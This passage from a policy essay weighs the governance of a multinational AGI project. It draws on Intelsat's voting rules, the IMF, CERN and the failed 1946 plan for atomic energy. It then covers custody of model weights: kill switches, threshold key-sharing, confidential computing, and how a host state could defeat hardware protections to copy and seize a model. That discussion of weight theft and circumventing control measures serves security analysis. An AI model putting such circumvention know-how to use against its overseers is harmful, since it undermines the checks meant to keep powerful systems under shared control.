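The founders had agreed to negotiate permanent terms later, and by the time talks opened in 1969, membership had grown from 19 to 69. The talks took 27 months. Under the new treaty, which came into force in 1973, no member of the board could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much its country used the system. The board divided any excess equally among the other members, which increased the smallest members' votes by the largest proportion.

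The treaty also gave the board two ways to make an important decision. It needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could block the first way alone, but it needed three allies to block the second.

The table shows how Intelsat's 1973 rule would work for MacAskill's nine founders if nobody else voted and the eight allies had equal shares.

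| Rule for major decisions | What is needed to pass one | US index | Each ally's index | Can the US be outvoted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, two thirds of founders' votes | The US alone | 100% | 0% | No |
| The same, plus six of nine founders | The US and any five allies | 25% | 9% | No |
| Two thirds of all equity, sold or unsold | All nine founders | 11% | 11% | No |
| Intelsat's rule from 1973 | The US and any four allies, or any six allies without it | 22% | 10% | Yes |

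The United States has a veto under the founders' condition but not under the 1973 rule, yet its index is almost the same under both. A government that cared mainly about preventing disasters would regard the veto as the most important difference in the table. The index does not reflect this difference because it gives equal weight to the power to pass a decision and the power to block one.

### Why Washington accepted a cap

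The United States could have refused the new terms. The 1964 agreement stayed in force until a permanent one replaced it, and the replacement needed support from members holding two thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half, so it could have blocked the replacement and kept its majority for as long as the other members stayed in the organisation.

Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of the talks, recalled that the Americans gave way partly because they expected their use of the system to grow more slowly than everyone else's, so that their share would fall with or without a cap. Their share did fall, and in 1996 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put it at 19 per cent, less than half of what the cap allowed.

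Washburn also believed that COMSAT, the private company that held the American share and managed the satellites, saw that an organisation with so many members had to become more international. COMSAT still kept a contract to manage the system for another six years, and the decision that mattered most to the US government, which type of satellite to use, had already been made.

The Americans also had power that did not appear in the voting rules. European governments wanted their own satellites but had no reliable rocket to launch them. The new treaty allowed members to set up regional satellite systems as long as they consulted the assembly, where each state had one vote. The assembly could only make recommendations, but the United States could refuse to launch the satellites.

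In January 1971, Johnson explained the American position to COMSAT's president in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*. The United States would promise launches only for systems that two thirds of the assembly found acceptable. Johnson saw only "the remotest possibility" of such a majority if the United States argued that a system would seriously harm Intelsat. So the American government expected to get its way even with one vote among dozens. European countries eventually responded by building their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

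It is much harder to see why a country leading in AGI would accept a cap. Intelsat recalculated its members' shares according to use, so the American share could fall without another negotiation, whereas MacAskill's 52 per cent is fixed. Tying it to use might be worse, because the country with the most advanced economy would probably use AGI most, gain votes, and then help decide who got access to the next model.

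The promise of later negotiations is also weaker than it looks, because MacAskill's draft sets a deadline for permanent arrangements but does not say what happens if members miss it. If the interim terms simply continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its majority by refusing to agree. The allies would be safer if the original treaty included a cap that took effect on a fixed date unless they voted to postpone it. The United States might refuse to sign such a treaty, but the allies would at least find out while it still needed their chips.

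### A veto at the IMF, equal votes at CERN

Slotten records that Britain used the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, as a model for Intelsat's voting. Weighted votes also suited Western Europe because they gave it far more influence than most of the world had.

The United States has only about 16.5 per cent of the IMF's votes, but it can block the most important decisions alone because they need 85 per cent. A high threshold can therefore give a member a veto without a large share of the votes. Groups of members can also have a veto. The members of the European Union, for example, have about a quarter of the votes and could block the same decisions if they voted together.

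Two of the IMF's rules resemble parts of MacAskill's plan but favour small countries more. The IMF divides about 5.5 per cent of its votes equally among all members. Half of the reserved equity in MacAskill's plan is also divided equally, but it may not carry votes. Changing the IMF's founding agreement requires the approval of three fifths of the member countries, as well as 85 per cent of the votes. MacAskill's founders' condition also counts each country equally, but it includes only nine countries.

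The IMF's recent history is less encouraging than Intelsat's. In 2010 its members agreed to a modest shift of votes towards large developing economies, which raised China's share from about 4 per cent to about 6. The reform could not take effect without the United States, and although the American government supported it, Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The American share of votes hardly changed, and the United States kept its veto.

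CERN gives each of its roughly 25 member states one vote in its council, although Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and the smallest members pay well under 1 per cent. If MacAskill's founders adopted that rule and kept their planned investments, the United States would provide 78 per cent of the founders' money and have 11 per cent of the votes.

No CERN member is as dominant in Europe as the United States is in AI, and the United States has never joined CERN. It contributed more than $500 million to the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator, and is an observer without a vote. CERN's larger members can also accept being outvoted because they are still free to build accelerators at home. A pooled monopoly on AI would take that freedom away, so an equal vote in it would be worth more to a small country than one at CERN, and a large country would give up more by granting it.

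## Who gives up what first: the 1946 plan for atomic energy

Governments have seriously tried only once to put a dangerous technology under a single international owner. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a United Nations authority that would control the world's uranium and every plant that could turn it into a bomb. The plan had effectively failed within a year, though talks continued until 1949. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about voting and about who had to give up an advantage first.

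### What the authority would own

Early in 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants for a plan for atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who headed a federal corporation that built dams and sold electricity, chaired the group. Its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They finished in March, and Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces much of the text.

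The consultants called an activity dangerous if it was, or could become, a step towards a bomb. That covered mining uranium and thorium, running plants that separate uranium or produce plutonium, and research on explosives. Only a new Atomic Development Authority would be allowed to do this work. States and their citizens could do everything else under licence, including most research and generating some nuclear power.

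This line depended on the consultants' expectation that reactors would run on "denatured" fuel, uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope that makes it useless for bombs but still good for power. They admitted that a country with enough skill and equipment could remove the added isotope. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the idea highly speculative and note that it never worked out. Without it, more power reactors would have fallen on the dangerous side of the line, and the authority would have run more of each country's electricity supply.

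The authority would also have kept the line under review, because the consultants expected discoveries to move it in either direction. The proposed AI consortium, MAGIC, would have a similar power over its compute threshold. Members of either body would accept a prohibition without knowing how much it would later cover. The risk that the prohibition would expand is greater with AI, because better training methods are mostly a reason to lower the threshold.

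Like MAGIC, the most detailed American plan for atomic energy did not propose a voting rule. Its consultants wrote that negotiators would have to work out, "with extraordinary care and ingenuity", how to keep the authority accountable to its members.

### Why own the mines instead of inspecting them?

The consultants rejected the obvious alternative, which was to let countries run their own mines and reactors under inspection. They reasoned that a reactor that makes plutonium can serve a power or a bomb programme, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended to do with the material, and the government could change its mind after the inspectors left. The consultants also thought that a ban policed only by inspectors would encourage cheating, since rival countries would still be doing the dangerous work themselves.

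International ownership makes it unnecessary to judge a country's intent. If only the authority may mine uranium, any national mine is a violation, whatever its owner plans to do with the ore. In the passage on rivalry that Atomic Archive reproduces, the consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". They said the same of a national plutonium reactor and any interference with the authority's own plants. Emery-Xu and colleagues make essentially the same argument about computing clusters.

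The consultants also argued for ownership because they thought an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind in knowledge and fail to recognise new dangers. Uranium separation plants like those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were hard to hide because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The consultants warned that this was "not a law of nature", and they were right. The centrifuges that later replaced such plants are much smaller and need far less electricity. The consultants also doubted that good scientists would want to spend their careers as inspectors.

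If the consultants were right about that too, MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence has a problem, because its inspectors would have to recognise new training methods when nobody was allowed to develop any. But the same argument led the consultants to give their authority the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, so the body responsible for preventing atomic war would have known more about the weapons than anyone else.

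Ownership would have reduced the need for inspection but not ended it, because a secret mine would have been a clear violation only once somebody found it. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the second report of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, in 1947, made 21 proposals on inspections and surveys, six of them about hidden activities. Inspectors could have visited any accessible place, though they would sometimes have needed a warrant. A government that wanted to keep foreigners out therefore had almost as much reason to dislike ownership as inspection.

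### What the United States would keep

In the section on the transition, which Atomic Archive also reproduces, the consultants acknowledged that the United States would lose nearly everything behind its advantage once the plan was in full operation. No country would legally own atomic weapons, the materials for them or the plants that made them, and the authority would have spread its own plants among several countries. The consultants argued that the United States would lose its monopoly anyway, probably within five to twenty years, so the plan would only speed up the loss. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three and a half years after the report.

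Until the plan was in full operation, the United States would keep most of what it had. It would give negotiators some theoretical information at the start, and give the authority more as it took on each new task. The bombs, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the Los Alamos laboratory would stay on American soil at first, and the plants could keep running. If the plan collapsed during the transition, the consultants wrote, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

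The report set no date by which the United States had to stop making bombs and left open whether the authority would destroy the existing ones or keep them. Zaidi and Dafoe think the second omission was probably deliberate, because some Americans wanted to destroy the bombs and others wanted the UN to use them to keep the peace.

The consultants thought the plan fixed only part of the timetable. The authority had to take control of raw materials first, since nothing else would work without that, but most of the other steps could come in various orders. They wrote that the order might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They treated it as a separate problem and left it to the diplomats, who never solved it.

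### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's answer

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN commission, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch told officials that he would not be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he made important changes to it. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) contains his speech of 14 June.

The biggest change concerned punishment. Baruch wanted the treaty to fix severe penalties for five kinds of violation, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the authority's work. Under his plan, the five permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to protect a violator. He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. The United States would stop making bombs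 and dispose of its existing ones only when an adequate system of control, including the punishments, was working effectively.

Baruch also weakened the principle of ownership. The authority would have "dominion" over uranium, but Wu reports that the American proposal left the mines in national hands, under international control, and gave the authority ownership of the ore they produced. The commission later agreed that the authority need not own the mines. This was easier for mining countries to accept, but it gave up much of the advantage the consultants had seen in ownership. Once national mines were legal, inspectors would have to track the ore from each one to make sure none went missing.

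Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Every country would first agree not to make, possess or use atomic weapons and, within three months, destroy any it had. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, Gromyko wanted to consider ways to check compliance only after this ban was in force. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would supervise the system with its vetoes intact. Zaidi and Dafoe write that, according to historians, the Soviet government did not expect the United States to accept the proposal.

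| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The authority surveys the world's uranium and takes control of it | All states ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months |
| Late steps | The United States stops making bombs and gives up those it has | States agree how to check that everyone obeys the ban |
| Who is exposed if it collapses halfway | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its uranium while the United States still has bombs | The United States, which has destroyed its bombs and cannot check on Soviet work |
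| Who can block punishment | No single state | Any permanent member of the Security Council |

According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side made any concessions in the following six months. At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the Council sent the problem back to the commission.

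In November 1948 the General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. All six votes against came from the Soviet bloc, and the Soviet Union in effect cast three of them, because two of its republics, Ukraine and Byelorussia, had separate seats. But the Assembly could only recommend the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Was the majority the real objection?

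Gromyko explained the Soviet objection to majority rule at a UN Security Council meeting on 5 March 1947, which is listed in *Security Council official records, 2nd year* (1947). According to the Wanganui Chronicle's press report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (1947), he expected the authority to have a majority that might make one-sided decisions, and he said the Soviet people could not count on that majority's goodwill. The Soviet Union would not let such a body decide the fate of its economy. Gromyko also predicted that under international management, countries would end up dividing the profits according to their shares.

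A later version of the complaint was that the plan would create an international trust dominated by the United States, which could always count on a voting majority. This version is summarised in a New Zealand parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand.

In a commission of twelve members with one vote each, every member has the same voting power under simple majority rule, as measured by the Banzhaf index. But the index leaves out alliances, and if ten of the twelve usually vote together, the other two have almost no power. In 1946 the Soviet Union, the second strongest country in the world, expected to lose under a rule that gave every country the same vote. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" has the opposite problem, because the strongest country has enough votes to ignore its partners.

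The commission tried to answer this fear. In its second report, it proposed that the authority hold raw materials, nuclear fuel and dangerous plants as a trustee for all the member states jointly. The treaty would set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles, so that no majority could later change them to its advantage. This is a reasonable protection for a state that expects to be outvoted, because it can refuse to sign a treaty whose terms it dislikes. But it covers only decisions that negotiators can foresee, and somebody would still have to decide when a new discovery had made a safe activity dangerous. Gromyko had already called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and the new details did not change the Soviet position.

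There are good reasons to doubt that votes were the main obstacle. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Documents from Stalin's archive, which the historian David Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Stalin followed the talks closely. Holloway cautions that this does not mean Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticise the American plan while offering an alternative. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up American bombs either.

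The Soviet Union also had reasons for secrecy. A survey of its uranium and factories would have revealed targets to the Americans at a time when several of their generals favoured a preventive war. Zaidi and Dafoe add that openness could have weakened the regime's control at home.

Stalin accepted some forms of inspection, at least on paper. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Within a month Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies, but these would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Later Soviet proposals allowed periodic visits to declared plants but, in the commission's view, made almost no provision for finding hidden ones.

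Stalin would almost certainly have gone on building the bomb even if the Americans had let the Soviet Union keep its veto, so majority rule probably wasn't why the plan failed. The complaint about it may still have been fair. Skobeltsyn, who wanted a more constructive policy, also thought that any international control organisation would in reality probably be American, and the votes of 1946 and 1948 suggest that he had a point. Even a Soviet government willing to give up the bomb would have wanted some protection against being outvoted.

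The veto over punishments was probably less important than either side claimed. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, even with war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought Baruch was wrong to put so much emphasis on the veto.

Gromyko's complaint about the economy is harder to dismiss, because it concerned everyday decisions such as where to build a reactor and how much fuel to supply. No country would start a war over a delayed power station, so one that lost such a vote would have to accept the result.

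### Why neither side would go first

A friendlier majority would not have settled who had to make concessions first. Wallace compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrets of how far its scientists had got and how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch was asking it to show both at once. The United States would keep its bombs, factories and bombers, and could then decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could abandon the plan partway through without losing much.

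This order would have been unequal even if the Americans were sincere. If a plan has four stages, and each of the first three has an 80 per cent chance of leading to the next, the plan has only a 51 per cent chance of reaching the fourth (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A country whose main concession comes in the fourth stage may therefore never have to make it, while one whose main concession comes in the first is certain to make it once the plan begins. Gromyko's order would have given the same advantage to the Soviet Union.

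Whether a country can take back what it has given also matters. If the plan had collapsed, the United States could have seized the authority's plants on its own soil, but the Soviet Union could not have taken back what it had revealed about the location of its uranium. The United States would also have given up one thing it could not take back, the theoretical information. The consultants thought this might save a rival a year or so of work, or perhaps no time at all.

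The two sides could in theory have exchanged smaller concessions one at a time, so that neither would have lost much if the deal collapsed. The secrecy around the American arsenal made that difficult. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, American war planners assumed in January 1946 that there were 196 bombs when there were about seven, and even Truman had no clear idea of the number. An offer to scrap one bomb for every few mines surveyed would have shown the Soviet Union how weak the arsenal was, and each bomb scrapped would have been about a seventh of it.

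The 1946 plan would therefore have been unequal under any voting rule. Every country would eventually have had the same formal rights, but during the transition the United States could have kept making bombs while the others gave up the right to start. The length of the transition would have depended on when the control system counted as "adequate", and the United States would have had a large say in that.

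Proposals for AI also differ in who gives up what first. MacAskill's plan is closer to Baruch's, because the United States starts with a majority and negotiates permanent terms later. Miotti's 2023 treaty is closer to Gromyko's, because the ban takes effect before the parties have agreed on the agency that would check compliance. MAGIC's supporters expect the United States and a few others to stop first, so the leader would make the first large concession, which American officials found unacceptable in 1946.

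### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe draw some encouragement from the fact that a plan that would normally have looked naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima. This happened because the technology was frightening and a terrible war had made people more open to radical ideas. But the support was shallow, and by the middle of 1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

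They doubt that better-informed officials could have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a mortal threat. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American one.

They think a more equal balance of power is one of the few changes that might have helped, because it would have made a bargain with similar concessions on both sides easier to find. AI looks more promising in this respect. No country has a monopoly, and Scher and colleagues expect a Chinese company to catch up about six months into an American pause. But Emery-Xu and colleagues argued that the gain from cheating is greatest when rivals are almost level. Near-equality might therefore make it easier to draw up a fair timetable but harder for rivals to trust each other to keep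 to it.

Private ownership also makes AI harder to hand over. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs and the plants that made them, so Truman had something to offer. Private companies now own most of the leading models and the computers that train them. A government would have to buy or compel its own companies' cooperation before it could transfer anything to an international body. Several American companies are also close to the frontier, and each would want the others to stop first, so the government would have to settle who goes first at home as well as abroad.

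AI also has no close equivalent to uranium. The consultants could treat a national mine as a violation because rich ore occurred in relatively few places and uranium had few important uses outside atomic energy. The nearest thing in AI is the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, which come from a small group of companies. An international body might control that supply, but it could hardly outlaw every national data centre, because businesses, hospitals and governments depend on them. It could treat only clusters above a certain size as violations in themselves.

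For the same reason, Gromyko's complaint about the economy would be stronger today. Atomic power was only a hope in 1946, but AI is already used throughout the economy. A majority that controlled the most advanced AI could affect far more of a member's economic life than one that controlled uranium.

Chips would be easier to hand over than bombs would have been in 1946. They are numerous and inspectors can count them, so rivals could give them up in matching batches, which they could not have done with seven bombs. Model weights would be much harder because, unlike a bomb, a model can be copied before it is handed over, and no inspector can prove that a country hasn't kept a copy. The copy would become outdated as the international body built better models, but if the body began as slowly as MAGIC's supporters want, that might take years.

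## Who holds the data centres, the model weights and the expertise

If a host state seizes the data centres, votes and timetables matter little. The consultants who planned for atomic energy in 1946 thought some country might seize a uranium plant, so they wrote a rule about where the plants should be located.

### Spreading the plants

Under the consultants' plan, the charter would spread the Atomic Development Authority's reactors, separation plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. The consultants relied on this arrangement because they did not expect the Authority to defend its own property. In the chapter on organisation that Atomic Archive reproduces, they wrote that a UN guard could be "little more than a token" against the country around it. The arrangement was supposed to work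 even if the United Nations collapsed.

The authority would also keep stocks small and choose designs that were hard to convert to military use. The consultants estimated that, with these precautions, a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. Other countries would notice the seizure and could use that time to prepare.

The authority would have divided the dangerous plants, which produced electricity as a by-product, among countries mainly for security, putting strategic balance ahead of cost. Each host country could then have chosen the site within its borders and decided how to use the power. Harmless power plants could have gone to the countries that bid the most for them.

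### What a host state could take

Very little of this works for AI. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and could be sent abroad over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. Whoever obtains the weights can in some cases use the full model at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train, according to research quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). Keeping stocks small doesn't help, because a thief needs only one copy.

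The other members would not have a year of warning either. A country that seized a reactor in 1946 would still have had to extract the plutonium and build the bombs, but a country that seized a data centre already running the model could use it the next day. If it copied the weights instead, the other members might not know, because the original would still be in place.

How much a seizure matters also depends on whether a lead in AI compounds. A rival six months behind would work at an eighth of the leader's speed if AI doubled the speed of AI research every two months, but at 84 per cent of the leader's speed if the doubling took two years. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version of the plan, MacAskill writes that he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be relatively muted. That would make a seizure less decisive, though still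 very valuable.

The hardest part of the 1946 rule to reproduce is the balance between host countries. Chips in Germany would not offset a model in Texas unless Germany also had the model's weights. The project would therefore have to give each host a working copy, and every additional copy could be stolen. Reactors were safer to distribute because they could not be carried away.

### Half the machines abroad, and nine kill switches

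MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would put half of its computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. He argues in Forethought's note that this would make the project more attractive to Washington, and that electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand in the United States. The consultants of 1946 would have objected to letting cost and convenience decide a strategic question.

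If the United States seized its half of the project's computing power and the eight allies held equal shares of the other half, it would have eight times as much as any one of them. The allies could match it only by acting together, and even then the United States could add the data centres that American companies run outside the project. The draft treaty would also allow the allies' entire half to be located in one allied country. The treaty does not list siting as a major decision, so the United States could apparently choose that country with its own votes.

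MacAskill's first safeguard is to give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches. New Zealand, for example, could then shut the machines down if the United States took full control after the project had built AGI. He concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". In a milder version, each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. If ownership were proportional to investment, the other eight founders would together own about 22 per cent of the founders' chips, and destroying those would slow an American takeover but not stop it.

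Kill switches also conflict with isolating data centres from outside networks, a security measure that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends for a project run by the US government. Isolation rules out a remote shutdown device, so even the president would have to give the order through a designated person inside the project. An American president could probably count on that person, but a Dutch prime minister would be relying on someone on American soil, whom the American government could arrest or replace.

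Bostrom's version, in which data centres stop unless enough governments keep approving their work, would suit isolated sites better. A courier could bring each site a new code every week, and a seized site would stop when its last code expired, as long as the host could not disable the lock.

Missiles would be a cruder kill switch. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the question of whether states should agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. The host of an exposed data centre would know that other countries could destroy it. But only countries that could strike the host and survive its response would gain power this way, which excludes most of the countries that a shared project is supposed to reassure.

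All these methods stop particular machines. A government that planned a takeover would copy the weights first, then run the model on machines that no foreign leader could switch off.

### Nine shares of a key, any six of which are enough

The second safeguard is meant to prevent that. If this is technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought suggests a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

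In the simplest case, two of three countries must agree to unlock the weights. The project encrypts the weights with a key, which is a number, say 7. It then picks a random straight line with height 7 at position 0. The line might have heights 10, 13 and 16 at positions 1, 2 and 3, and each country gets one of these points. Any two countries can draw the line through their points and read off the 7 at position 0. A country with only one point can draw a line from it to every possible key, so it learns nothing about the key.

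With nine founders and a threshold of six, the project replaces the line with a curve:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here *k* is the key, the five *a*'s are random, and founder number *n* receives the value f(n). Six points fix the curve and so reveal *k*. With five points, exactly one curve fits each possible key, so five founders together know no more about it than an outsider. (Computers do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes every key equally likely.)

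This is far more equal than MacAskill's allocation of votes. The United States would have one share, the same as New Zealand. Any six of the nine founders could read the weights together, and 28 of the 84 possible groups of six do not include the United States. The Five Eyes countries, with five shares, could not read the weights by themselves. If the United States insisted on a veto, the project could encrypt the weights twice, with one key held by the United States alone and another that any five of the eight allies could rebuild.

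However, the scheme protects a model only in storage. A chip normally needs unencrypted weights to run the model, so six founders would have to supply their shares to decrypt it on a machine. Whoever controlled that machine could keep a copy of the weights and use it without asking for the shares again.

Researchers are trying to avoid decryption by computing directly on encrypted data. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a way to do this with a model that has 8 billion weights, about 1 per cent as many as DeepSeek-V3. The main aim is to hide users' questions from the company running the model, and hiding the model from its host as well would take even more computing. According to *TurboFHE* (2026), an earlier system ran more slowly on eight chips than on four, even within one machine, because the links between the chips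 were too slow.

Other methods split the computation among several parties so that none sees all the data, but the parties have to exchange messages many times. If producing each word fragment took 1,000 exchanges between Washington and Tokyo, the signals' travel time through the cable would alone delay the first fragment by nearly two minutes.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a cheaper option, which is to split the model's weights between two data centres so that neither can run the model alone. The split would probably have to be fairly even, because a host with nearly all of the weights might be able to train a replacement for the rest.

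### Chips that hide a model from their owner

The more practical approach, called confidential computing, is to decrypt the weights only inside hardware that keeps them from the machine's operator. Cloud companies already sell this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that the operator's software never receives. It also signs a record of the program it has loaded, which someone in another country can check before sending any secrets.

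The project could then encrypt its weights so that only named chips could decrypt them, another option in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A stolen copy of the weights would be useless on any other chip. If the named chips also needed regular approval from six founders, the kill switches would cover every machine able to run the model.

The slowdown from confidential computing is no longer much of an obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same work on the same eight chips with the protection on and off. The protection slowed well-configured models by about 1 to 3 per cent and training by 10 to 13 per cent. The paper did not test whether the protection held.

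Against a host state, it might not hold for long. Asad and colleagues explain that the design distrusts the operator's software but trusts whoever has the physical machine not to attack the hardware, and that researchers have recently shown such attacks to be practical. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the trend has been towards designs that sacrifice resistance to physical attack for speed. *CloakLM* (2026) contains a similar example. While a model runs, its weights sit unencrypted in the memory of Nvidia's AI chips, behind access controls, because encrypting them there would slow every step. (Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted there too, but the account in *CloakLM* is more specific.)

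These compromises are reasonable for a cloud company, which would lose its customers if it tampered with their machines. A government that had just seized the most powerful AI in the world would have less reason to worry about its reputation, and would have the machines, good engineers and plenty of time. Its partners might not find out right away, because the chip's signed record does not establish who is operating it. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) recommends that chipmakers and cloud companies close this gap.

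Everyone would also have to trust the chipmakers. AMD, Intel and Nvidia are American companies, so the allies would depend on firms that take orders from the government they wanted protection against. Americans would also worry, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a national project built from existing components could have Chinese devices hidden deep inside its data centres.

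### The order of 12 June 2026

A host state can shut its partners out without seizing anything. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

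The government cited national security, and Anthropic disputed the evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and at the end of the month it lifted the restrictions. Mythos 5 still went to selected American organisations first, while Anthropic worked with the government on access for foreign ones (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

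A similar order to the contractor of a shared project would send its Japanese and German researchers home and cut off their governments, even though every country would still have the same votes. A treaty could forbid such orders, and breaking a treaty would have worse consequences for the United States than instructing one of its own companies. But treaties don't always protect international bodies. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat a visa to address the UN General Assembly in New York, although it had agreed to admit people the UN invited. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva within three weeks, but moving a data centre would take much longer.

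### Knowledge that goes home

MacAskill's project would own its models and inventions, but it would hire companies to do the work, and all the companies he gives as examples are American-owned. Their staff would learn how to train the models and fix them when something went wrong. If the partnership broke down, the allies might have half the machines but few people who knew how to use them.

An international staff would spread that knowledge. The consultants of 1946 wanted to give much weight to nationality when recruiting, partly so that member countries would feel close to the authority. MAGIC would also recruit internationally, but Hausenloy and colleagues propose vetting its researchers, monitoring their private lives, having them work in separate compartments, and making them promise not to join similar projects after they leave.

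MAGIC would threaten leakers with prison but have no prisons of its own, so it would depend on its members' courts. A government that had gained from a leak might be reluctant to jail the citizen responsible.

Someone would also have to decide which countries' background checks to accept. MacAskill chose the Five Eyes countries partly because they already share secrets, which gives a Canadian engineer an advantage over a Dutch or Korean one. If the United States vetted everyone, it could decide which nationalities learned the most. If each country vetted its own people, the project would be only as secure as its least careful member.

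Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. The public didn't find out, but the Soviet Union had several spies inside the project. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, came to Los Alamos with the British scientists and passed on details of the plutonium bomb. His colleague William Penney went home to lead the work on Britain's own bomb, tested in 1952. Unlike Fuchs, Penney was no traitor, but he too took away knowledge that the United States wanted to keep. The Americans shut Britain out after the war, so Penney's knowledge was part of what Britain gained from contributing to the project.

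Equal access to expertise therefore makes secrets harder to keep. The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview with the security researchers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, lists highly international research teams among the American weaknesses that spies could exploit. A reader of Forethought's paper on Intelsat thought it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to stop its technology from spreading, and that this alone might be reason enough to reject the idea.

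### One neutral site or many copies

To avoid choosing between MAGIC's largest members, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest building it in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. Neither power would hold the machines, so custody would be more equal between them than in a project with half its computing power in the United States.

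A single site is also the opposite of what the consultants recommended in 1946. Whoever seized it would get everything, and a small host could not do much to stop a great power. Singapore would be an awkward place for a large data centre. It uses about 6.5 gigawatts of electricity on average, so a one-gigawatt site would add roughly 15 per cent. Singapore also imports nearly all the fuel for its power stations, which would give its suppliers some influence over the project.

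Hausenloy and colleagues allow for a network of fewer than ten laboratories instead of a single site, but warn that this would make security and control harder. For example, if nine sites each had an independent 5 per cent chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 37 per cent.

Belfield proposes two kinds of access for members of an allied project, and both lead to the same conflict. In the first, people use the model over a network while it stays on the project's machines. In the second, the project transfers the model to a licensed organisation in each country, and that organisation can adapt it and run it locally.

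| Arrangement | If the host turns against the others | Where a thief could find a working model |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral site | They lose the model and the machines | One place |
| Half in the United States, half with allies, both running the model | The allies still have a working half | At least two places |
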